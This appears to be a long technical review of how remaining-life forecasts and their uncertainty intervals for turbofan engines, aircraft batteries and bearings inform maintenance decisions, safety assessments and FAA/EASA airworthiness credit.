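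One test on the FD001 dataset used 80 engines for training and 20 for evaluation. Three classifiers and one degradation model estimated the probability of failure within the next ten cycles, and the planner replaced an engine when this probability passed a threshold. When a failure cost ten times as much as a planned replacement, the best classifier came within 1.6% of the cost achievable with perfect prediction. A rule that used a full distribution from the same kind of network came within 4.8%. Its cost was higher because it replaced 13 of the 20 engines one ten-cycle step earlier.

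No engine failed under either rule. A single failure among the 20 would have raised the first figure from 1.6% to about 47%, so the ranking could easily change with another set of engines. Kamariotis and colleagues say that 20 engines are too few for a reliable estimate.

The models greatly overstated the probability of failure. When Kamariotis and colleagues tuned the replacement threshold on the training engines, the best value for one classifier was 0.85, even when a failure cost 100 times as much as a replacement. With calibrated probabilities, waiting for an 85% chance of failure would have let many engines fail. Because the probabilities were overstated, this threshold prevented every failure among the training engines and wasted less of their life than a lower threshold would have.

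Badly calibrated probabilities can support good decisions if the operator tunes the decision rule to them. For a rule with one threshold, tuning has the same effect as recalibrating the forecast at a single point. But the operator has to retune the rule whenever costs change, whereas a calibrated forecast can be used with any costs. Tuning also requires data that include failures. When the threshold was raised from 0.85 to 0.9, two of the 80 training engines failed. Even with no failures among 80 engines, the true failure rate could still be 3.7%, enough to multiply the operator's costs by more than four.

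Kamariotis and colleagues also tested the value of sharpness on 2,000 artificial components. They drew forecast errors of roughly 40% in one experiment and 15% in another, and matched the stated uncertainty to the errors in both. Costs were much closer to those under perfect forecasts when the errors were smaller. This is fairly direct evidence that sharper forecasts save money when the stated uncertainty is right, although the errors followed an assumed distribution.

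A poor replacement rule can lead to costly decisions even when the forecast is good. In a version with spare parts, the planner ordered a spare for one engine at cycle 170, for delivery at cycle 190, but removed the engine at cycle 180 because the replacement rule did not account for whether a spare was in stock. The engine would have lasted until cycle 200, and the ten idle cycles cost as much as the replacement itself.

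### When the cautious forecast costs more

In Parthasarathy and colleagues' study of drifting instruments, acting on the 10% quantile cost more than acting on a point forecast in all four C-MAPSS subsets, including FD001, whose result is described in the previous section. The table gives the total cost, again with a readjustment costing 1 and a violation 5. The last column gives the cost per violation above which the quantile would have been the cheaper trigger.

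| Subset | Point forecast | 10% quantile | No action before a violation | Violations, point and quantile | Break-even cost per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 1,193 | 2,516 | 1,734 | 90, 26 | 26 |
| FD002 | 16,298 | 29,101 | 23,412 | 2,047, 152 | 12 |
| FD003 | 9,140 | 9,339 | 28,830 | 13, 11 | 105 |
| FD004 | 15,445 | 22,136 | 20,706 | 2,296, 823 | 10 |

On three subsets, the cautious policy cost more than readjusting only after each violation. Parthasarathy and colleagues argue that uncertainty estimates are most valuable where point forecasts are least reliable, and the low break-even costs for FD002 and FD004 support this. But they do not report the quantile's coverage, so readers cannot tell whether the extra readjustments came from a correct 10% quantile or from one that was far too early.

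The simulation also seems doubtful. Readjusting at fixed intervals prevented no violations on any subset, even with 1,317 readjustments on FD004. Real readjustments would surely prevent some, so perhaps a planned readjustment did not reset the recorded drift. If so, the cautious policy may have readjusted repeatedly to prevent the same violation.

Other work proposes maintenance rules without isolating the benefit of using the interval. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* suggests immediate maintenance when the predicted life is under 20 cycles and the uncertainty is low, and an extra inspection whenever the uncertainty exceeds 15% of the predicted life. If "uncertainty" means one standard deviation, a typical value of 10 cycles would trigger an inspection for every engine with a predicted life below 67 cycles. That might be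 practical if the inspection is a quick visual check, but not if it requires removing the engine.

*Optimization of Predictive Maintenance Schedules under Uncertainty* (2026) combines calendar limits, usage limits and uncertain remaining-life estimates in one scheduling rule. In a small artificial example, this rule clearly beat simpler ones based on the calendar, usage or a remaining-life threshold alone. The paper attributes most of the gain to combining the three kinds of information rather than to better calibration.

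### Telling a pilot when to land

A battery-powered aircraft allows a much better test, because engineers can run the battery down, recharge it and repeat the experiment. Hogge, Bole and colleagues did this at NASA's Langley Research Center with a one-third-scale, remotely piloted model of an aerobatic plane (*Verification of a Remaining Flying Time Prediction System for Small Electric Aircraft*, 2015). They defined failure as a battery charge below 30%, the reserve for a safe landing. Operators said they needed two minutes' warning before the charge fell that low.

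The forecast has four steps:

1. A Kalman filter estimates the present charge from measured current and voltage.
2. The flight plan gives the expected motor power for each remaining part of the flight. Adding and subtracting 30% gives a maximum and a minimum.
3. A second filter estimates any unexpected electrical load.
4. A battery model runs forward under each power level until the charge reaches 30%.

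The result is an earliest, a middle and a latest time. The 30% margin has no stated probability, so this range is not strictly a prediction interval and nobody can check its coverage. Hogge and colleagues instead set requirements for the alarm. In at least 90% of trials it had to sound no later than two minutes before the charge reached 30%, and in at least 90% no earlier than three minutes before. The first limit protects the landing reserve, and the second prevents unnecessarily short flights. An operator can judge these requirements more easily than a coverage figure, and meeting them still requires both reliability and precision.

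For the tests, the team strapped the aircraft down in a chamber and ran its propeller through a typical flight. In some runs, they also switched on an extra load without warning. The alarm sounded within the permitted minute in 25 of 26 runs, which met the requirement for the share of successful trials. The result is weaker evidence about future flights, because it shows only that the true success rate is at least 83%, at 95% confidence. With one miss, the team would have needed 46 runs to demonstrate a rate of at least 90% at the same confidence.

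The alarm and the test both used the filter's estimate of the charge, so an error in that estimate could make a late alarm appear to be on time. Hogge and colleagues checked for this by letting the batteries rest after each run and calculating the charge from their voltage. The filter's estimate was within five percentage points of the calculated charge in 103 of 104 measurements. But if a flight used 70 points of charge in 14 minutes, an error of five points would equal one minute, the entire width of the permitted window.

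In one run, the forecasts overestimated the remaining flying time until the hidden load came on at about five minutes. The filter detected the load quickly, and the predicted time fell at once. This update was more useful than any reasonable interval issued at takeoff would have been, but it came in time only because the load appeared well before the battery ran low.

The work later moved from the chamber to real flights. In *Flight Tests of a Remaining Flying Time Prediction System*, Hogge, Kulkarni and colleagues (2017) used the two-minute alarm to tell the pilot to begin landing, including in flights with faults. *Remaining Flying Time Prediction Implementing Battery Prognostics Framework for Electric UAV's*, by Kulkarni, Hogge and Quach, describes flight tests of the same kind of alarm.

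These tests are more convincing than the engine simulations because they used real hardware, the requirement was agreed in advance, and the team could observe the outcome every time. They show that an accurate forecast with a well-chosen alarm point is useful, but they do not compare it with a simpler alarm, such as one that sounds when the charge falls to a fixed level somewhat above 30%.

### False alerts and trust

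In simulations, the planner acts on every alert, but a mechanic who has opened several healthy engines may ignore the next one. Maintenance staff also often regard machine-learning models as black boxes, which makes an apparently wrong alert harder to accept. For a similar reason, Mitici and colleagues prefer an explicit cost rule to reinforcement learning, which gives little insight into its decisions.

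False alerts are common even with a good model, because failures are rare. Suppose that engines last 200 flights and a model checks every ten flights whether an engine will fail within the next ten. Only one check in 20 should raise an alert. If the model detects 95% of coming failures and raises a false alert at 5% of the other checks, half of its alerts are false. For a fault present in one machine in 1,000, a model with the same error rates would raise about 53 false alerts for every true one.

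De Pater and colleagues considered waiting for the predicted life to stay below the alarm threshold for several days in a row, which would filter out brief false alarms. Their search algorithm chose one day, which means no confirmation. That was sensible in the simulation, where a false alert only wasted some engine life and caused an unnecessary task. But if crews lost trust and dismissed one alert in ten, and each dismissed alert ended in a failure, the fleet would have about 82 more failures per decade. Its costs would rise by about 36%, which is more than the cost difference between imperfect and perfect forecasts. A confirmation rule might therefore save money in practice, even though the search did not favour one in the simulation.

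Correct alerts can look false too. In the previous section's example, the best rule replaced an engine when its chance of failing before the next slot was 4.5%, so more than 95 of every 100 engines removed at that point would have survived until then. A mechanic who takes an alert to mean that the engine is about to fail would conclude that the system is nearly always wrong. If the alert included a calibrated probability, the mechanic would at least know what to expect.

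The operator cannot count true and false alerts directly, because the failure times of engines removed before failure are unknown (censored). Examining removed parts is a partial substitute. If a forecast gave a part a high chance of failing soon, mechanics should usually find advanced wear. If they repeatedly find none, the forecasts are probably too pessimistic. For this check to work, the operator has to record the forecast probability before anyone opens the part, and examine some parts removed on schedule as well as those removed after an alert.

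## What an interval can contribute to a safety assessment

In a safety assessment, engineers compare the probability of each dangerous failure with the highest probability acceptable for a failure of that severity. For the worst failures of aircraft systems, that limit is about one in a billion per flight hour, whereas published prediction intervals for remaining life usually have a nominal level of 90% or 95%. Such an interval can still be useful, but only alongside a good deal of other evidence.

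### Severity classes and fixed life limits

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) standardized the criteria for safety assessments of large transport aircraft. A circular issued with it, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes an accepted way to meet those criteria. Engineers list everything that could go wrong with a system, sort the failures by the severity of their effects, and show that each is rare enough for its severity. The limits are usually average probabilities per flight hour.

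| Severity | Typical result | Required probability | Upper limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Smaller safety margins, much more work for the crew | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the last figure comes from a limit on the whole aircraft, whose systems together should cause less than one accident in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each kill people, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one accident in a billion flight hours. That figure therefore depends on a round guess about the number of failure conditions.

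Engine discs need a different approach, because no backup can take over from a disc that breaks apart. The US engine rules state that the failure probability of some single parts cannot sensibly be estimated as a number, and they rely on life limits instead. Section 33.70 (FAA, 2022) requires a maximum number of flight cycles for every rotor and major static part whose failure is likely to be hazardous. The manufacturer has to show that loads, materials and operating conditions are "sufficiently well known and predictable" to support the limit, and has to assess separately what effect a manufacturing defect could have before the part reaches that limit.

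For rotating parts, the FAA's *AC 33.70-1* (2022) sets the limit at the minimum number of cycles needed to start a crack about 0.030 inches long and 0.015 inches deep (0.8 by 0.4 mm). Most discs should therefore have no crack of that size when they are scrapped. A manufacturer cannot observe the shortest life among all the discs it will ever sell, so in practice "minimum" has to mean a very low quantile of disc life, much like the tolerance bounds described earlier. eCFR's *Disposition of life-limited aircraft parts* defines the limit as mandatory. A forecast can give an operator a reason to remove a disc early, but healthy sensor readings do not allow the operator to keep it past the limit.

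### How far a 95% bound is from the target

Suppose the failure of a part would be catastrophic, and the operator replaces it at its 95% lower bound, after 5,000 flight hours. Five percent of these parts fail before replacement, an average of about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. That is 10,000 times the target of 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour. To meet the target with the forecast alone, the chance of failure before replacement could be no more than 5,000 × 1/1,000,000,000, or 5 in a million, so the operator would need a 99.9995% lower bound.

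Proposals in the research literature are much looser. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* gives, as an example, a rule that calls for maintenance once an engine has a 5% chance of failing within 10 cycles. If engine life is normally distributed with a mean of 100 cycles and a standard deviation of 20, this means replacing engines at about cycle 61, by which time 2.6% have failed. With two-hour flights, that averages about 2 failures per 10,000 flight hours, which is about twenty times the limit for major failures. The one-in-a-billion limit would be the wrong comparison because losing one engine on a twin-engine aircraft is not normally catastrophic.

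### Extending a curve beyond the data

An analyst can calculate a 99.9995% bound from any fitted distribution, but the result depends mostly on which distribution they chose. In the table below, a normal, a lognormal and a Weibull distribution all have a 90% interval of 80 to 120 cycles.

| Family | 95% lower bound | 99% lower bound | 99.9995% lower bound | Chance of failure before cycle 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
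| Lognormal | 80 | 74 | 57 | about 5 in a million |
| Normal | 80 | 72 | 46 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Weibull | 80 | 68 | 32 | 17 in 10,000 |

The three distribution families still give roughly the same bounds at the 99% level. At the level that the safety target requires, the bounds differ by 25 cycles. A part due for replacement at cycle 57 is about 300 times as likely to fail before then under the Weibull distribution as under the lognormal.

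A large set of failure records could help to choose among these three curves, because their shapes also differ near the middle. It would not reveal a rare defect. If one part in 10,000 has a flaw that makes it fail around cycle 30, the true chance of failure before cycle 57 is at least 1 in 10,000, whichever curve fits the other parts. There is only a 7% chance that the 709 training engines in C-MAPSS would include such a part. Conformal prediction does not require choosing a curve, but with n calibration engines it cannot support an error rate below 1/(n + 1).

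This seems to be the best argument for the engine rules' approach. They require physical knowledge of how cracks start and grow, and a separate study of defects, because lifetime statistics provide very little information about either at this level.

### What service without failures can show

Operators may answer that their fleet has flown for years without a failure. Suppose each of n parts has the same probability p of failing before its replacement date, independently of the others. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

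(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

A thousand parts without a failure therefore show only that p is below about 0.3%. Showing that it is below 5 in a million takes 600,000 parts without a failure. The same formula applies to hours if the failure rate is constant, so showing that the rate is below one in a billion per hour takes 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to fly them. A single failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours.

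In 1993 the NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli used this kind of arithmetic to argue that testing cannot establish such rates for flight software. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the point differently that year. If every failure rate seemed equally credible beforehand, and a system has run for T hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is T/(T + t). After 10,000 hours without a failure, for example, the chance of another 10,000 is only 50%.

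A forecasting model's record is hard to use as evidence for two further reasons. Retraining changes the model, so the old version's record counts for the new one only if somebody can show that the change did no harm. The record also reflects the whole maintenance programme. If maintenance crews removed most parts on a fixed schedule before the forecast indicated removal, years without a failure are evidence for the schedule but provide almost no evidence about the forecast.

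### Forecasts as one layer of protection

A forecast does not have to reach one in a billion alone, because aircraft designers already combine redundancy, inspection, warnings and fixed limits. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), an earlier version of the safety circular, described the use of only one such principle as "seldom adequate". The benefit of combining a forecast with these measures depends on whether they fail independently.

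Suppose a dangerous fault develops once in 100,000 flight hours. The operator removes each affected part at the 95% lower bound of its forecast, so a calibrated forecast misses 5% of these faults. A separate inspection misses 10%. The probability that both miss a fault is

P(forecast misses) × P(inspection misses, given that the forecast missed).

If the two methods are independent, the second factor is 10%. In the worst case, the inspection misses every fault that the forecast missed, and the factor is 100%. An intermediate case is probably more realistic. Suppose neither method can detect 2% of all faults, such as cracks below the surface. Suppose also that the methods are independent for the remaining faults and that their overall miss rates are the same as before.

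| Relation between the layers | Faults missed by both | Missed faults per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5% | 1 in 20 million |
| 2% of faults hidden from both | 2.2% | 1 in 4.5 million |
| Inspection misses all that the forecast misses | 5% | 1 in 2 million |

Better inspections help much less when the layers share a blind spot. Halving the inspection's miss rate to 5% would halve the figure in the first row but lower the second only from 2.2% to 2.1%. If the layers were independent, adding a third that missed one fault in 50 would reduce the total to 1 in a billion hours. In the second row, no improvement could bring the figure below 2%, or 1 in 5 million hours, unless the new layer could detect the hidden faults.

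The Turøy helicopter had two monitoring methods, and neither gave a warning of the cracked gear. Layers of protection can also become dependent through the people who use them, since an inspector who has just read a reassuring forecast may look less carefully. Under a fixed life limit, a part is removed without anyone having to detect anything, which is an advantage here. The limit protects well against ordinary fatigue but poorly against defects that cause early failure, where monitoring could add most.

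### Advisory use and airworthiness credit

Regulators distinguish forecasts mainly by what they replace. If an operator uses a forecast only to remove parts earlier than the approved programme requires, a bad forecast wastes money but leaves the existing protection in place. The FAA's *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022) gives the example of an operator who replaces a brake when 5% of its wear remains, instead of the manufacturer's 2%, to avoid extra repair costs. Operators do not need FAA authorization for tasks they add themselves that do not affect airworthiness.

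They do need it when monitoring adds to, replaces or changes accepted maintenance, a use the FAA calls "certified for credit". Rajamani, in *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation*, gives an example from engine lubrication. Mechanics inspect magnetic plugs in the oil system every 100 flight hours for metal particles from worn bearings. The manufacturer then installs a sensor that counts particles continuously and extends the inspection interval to 500 hours. Rajamani calls this saving a maintenance credit. He uses "airworthiness credit" when the sensor is part of the original design, so there was never an older task to compare it with. The recent industry documents use "airworthiness credit" for both cases.

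The sensor now has to catch the faults that the missing inspections would have caught. Suppose, for illustration, that a damaged bearing sheds particles for 300 hours before it fails, and that each inspection independently misses the damage 10% of the time. With inspections every 100 hours, mechanics get three chances to find the damage and miss one fault in 1,000. With inspections every 500 hours, 40% of faults develop entirely between two inspections, and mechanics miss 10% of the others, for a total of 46%. To keep undetected faults at one in 1,000, the sensor can miss only 0.001/0.46, or about 1 in 460 faults. A sensor that misses 5% would leave the operator with 23 times as many undetected faults as before, although adding the same sensor to the old inspections would have clearly improved detection.

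### What the current rules ask about uncertainty

The FAA's circular, which is voluntary guidance, calls for a lot of evidence but sets no coverage, interval or maximum rate of missed faults. The required rigour depends on how critical the monitored system is. Monitoring that fulfils a regulatory requirement, such as an airworthiness limitation, counts as critical by default. It may never replace inspections designated as required inspection items in the operator's programme. The manufacturer has to specify alert levels and accuracy standards, and the operator needs a procedure for missing data, which may mean going back to the manual task. Operators without their own formal surveillance system should also report faults that the system missed and alerts that a workshop could not confirm. These data are suited to checking a forecast, but the circular does not call for comparing them with a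 stated probability.

In May 2025, SAE International, an engineering standards body, published *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems For Airworthiness Credit* (ARP7122). According to SAE's abstract, the aim is a level of integrity that matches the possible consequences for the aircraft. The document reduces the design task to nine questions, including one about criteria for success. Rajamani describes it as a roadmap with no prescriptive details. The engine version, *A Process for Utilizing Aerospace Propulsion Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit*, leaves the integrity level and the protective measures to the applicant and the regulator. An applicant could therefore propose a limit on failures before the interval's lower bound, or some other criterion.

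Sankararaman and Goebel wrote in 2015 that requirements for prognostics should ideally acknowledge uncertainty, so that engineers could verify and certify systems with it in mind. The American documents have changed only slightly in that direction.

European regulators are writing rules for machine learning in general. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026 it published a third issue of its concept paper on AI for comment, extending the guidance to further techniques and to advanced automation (EASA, 2026). In a summary for other regulators, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works within a declared operating domain, representative data, a link to the safety assessment, and checks for drift once the system is in use. The summary does not specify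 a coverage level. The evidence required depends on how much people rely on the system. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people act on the output without such a check.

EASA's earlier guidance would already be hard for an engine forecaster to satisfy. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), it calls for evidence that the operating domain has no safety gaps, and suggests dividing the domain into small cells and checking the data in each. Just five variables, such as route length, climate, altitude, thrust and age, with four ranges each, would give 1,024 cells. C-MAPSS has fewer training engines than that, and even one engine in a cell would be very little evidence of coverage there.

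*An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (Henry, Dogga and colleagues, 2026) reports that credit for health monitoring is limited to tasks that do not affect safety, and that assurance of the analysis software is "still being written". The FAA's circular seems less restrictive, since it provides for critical uses. The two may differ because the paper describes the industry process for setting ordinary scheduled maintenance, while mandatory life limits are in a separate section of the aircraft's documents.

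A report on the website of ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, treats tolerance of AI failure, automated supervision and human supervision as measures against such failures, and together these also amount to protection in layers.

### Proofs about the model

Formal verification is another possible source of evidence. It uses a program to prove that a model has a certain property for every input in a given range, not just those in a test set. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), Collins Aerospace contributed neural networks that predict remaining life, with future certification as the motive. Henry and colleagues designed their model so that a similar program could prove, for instance, that more estimated damage never raises the predicted life, but they have not yet run such a proof.

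Such a proof would rule out some absurd forecasts, which testing can't do. It would not establish coverage, because it concerns the model and not the engine. When Henry and colleagues withheld engines with an isolated fan fault from training, the typical error on those engines was 19.6 cycles, against 10 to 13 for the other faults. The sensors they used hardly registered the fault, so the estimated damage rose only part of the way and the predicted life stayed too high. A model with every property on their list could still make this error.

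### Evidence for a safety case

A safety case is the documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For an interval forecast that is to replace a required task, it would need at least the following:

1. The failure in question, its severity, and the share of the permitted probability that the forecast has to account for. This determines the level of the lower bound, so 95% should never be the starting point.
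2. A count of failures before that bound, with each engine as one observation, for every type of duty in which the forecast will be used.
3. A physical argument or a fixed limit for the part of the tail beyond the data.
4. A list of the faults that the sensors cannot detect, and the layer that protects against each of them.
5. A rule for missing or unfamiliar sensor readings, which returns the part to the older schedule.
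6. Continued checks in service, including examination of removed parts, and a new assessment whenever the model changes.

Simulated engines can provide little of this because, as Henry and colleagues point out, every N-CMAPSS engine has a fault and runs until it fails, unlike most engines in service.

An operator could collect much of the evidence by running the forecast alongside the existing inspections before asking for credit. In the bearing example, the operator would check whether the sensor had also detected each fault that mechanics found. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 460 takes about 1,400 such faults without a miss, or 70 years if the fleet has 20 a year. A smaller request needs much less evidence. If the operator extends the inspection interval only to 200 hours, mechanics alone would miss 5.5% of faults, so the sensor would be allowed to miss up to 1.8%. Showing this takes about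 165 faults without a miss, or roughly eight years, and less if several airlines pool their records. Because the trial includes only faults that mechanics can find, the operator would also have to take apart some of the bearings that had passed every check to learn about faults hidden from both the mechanics and the sensor.
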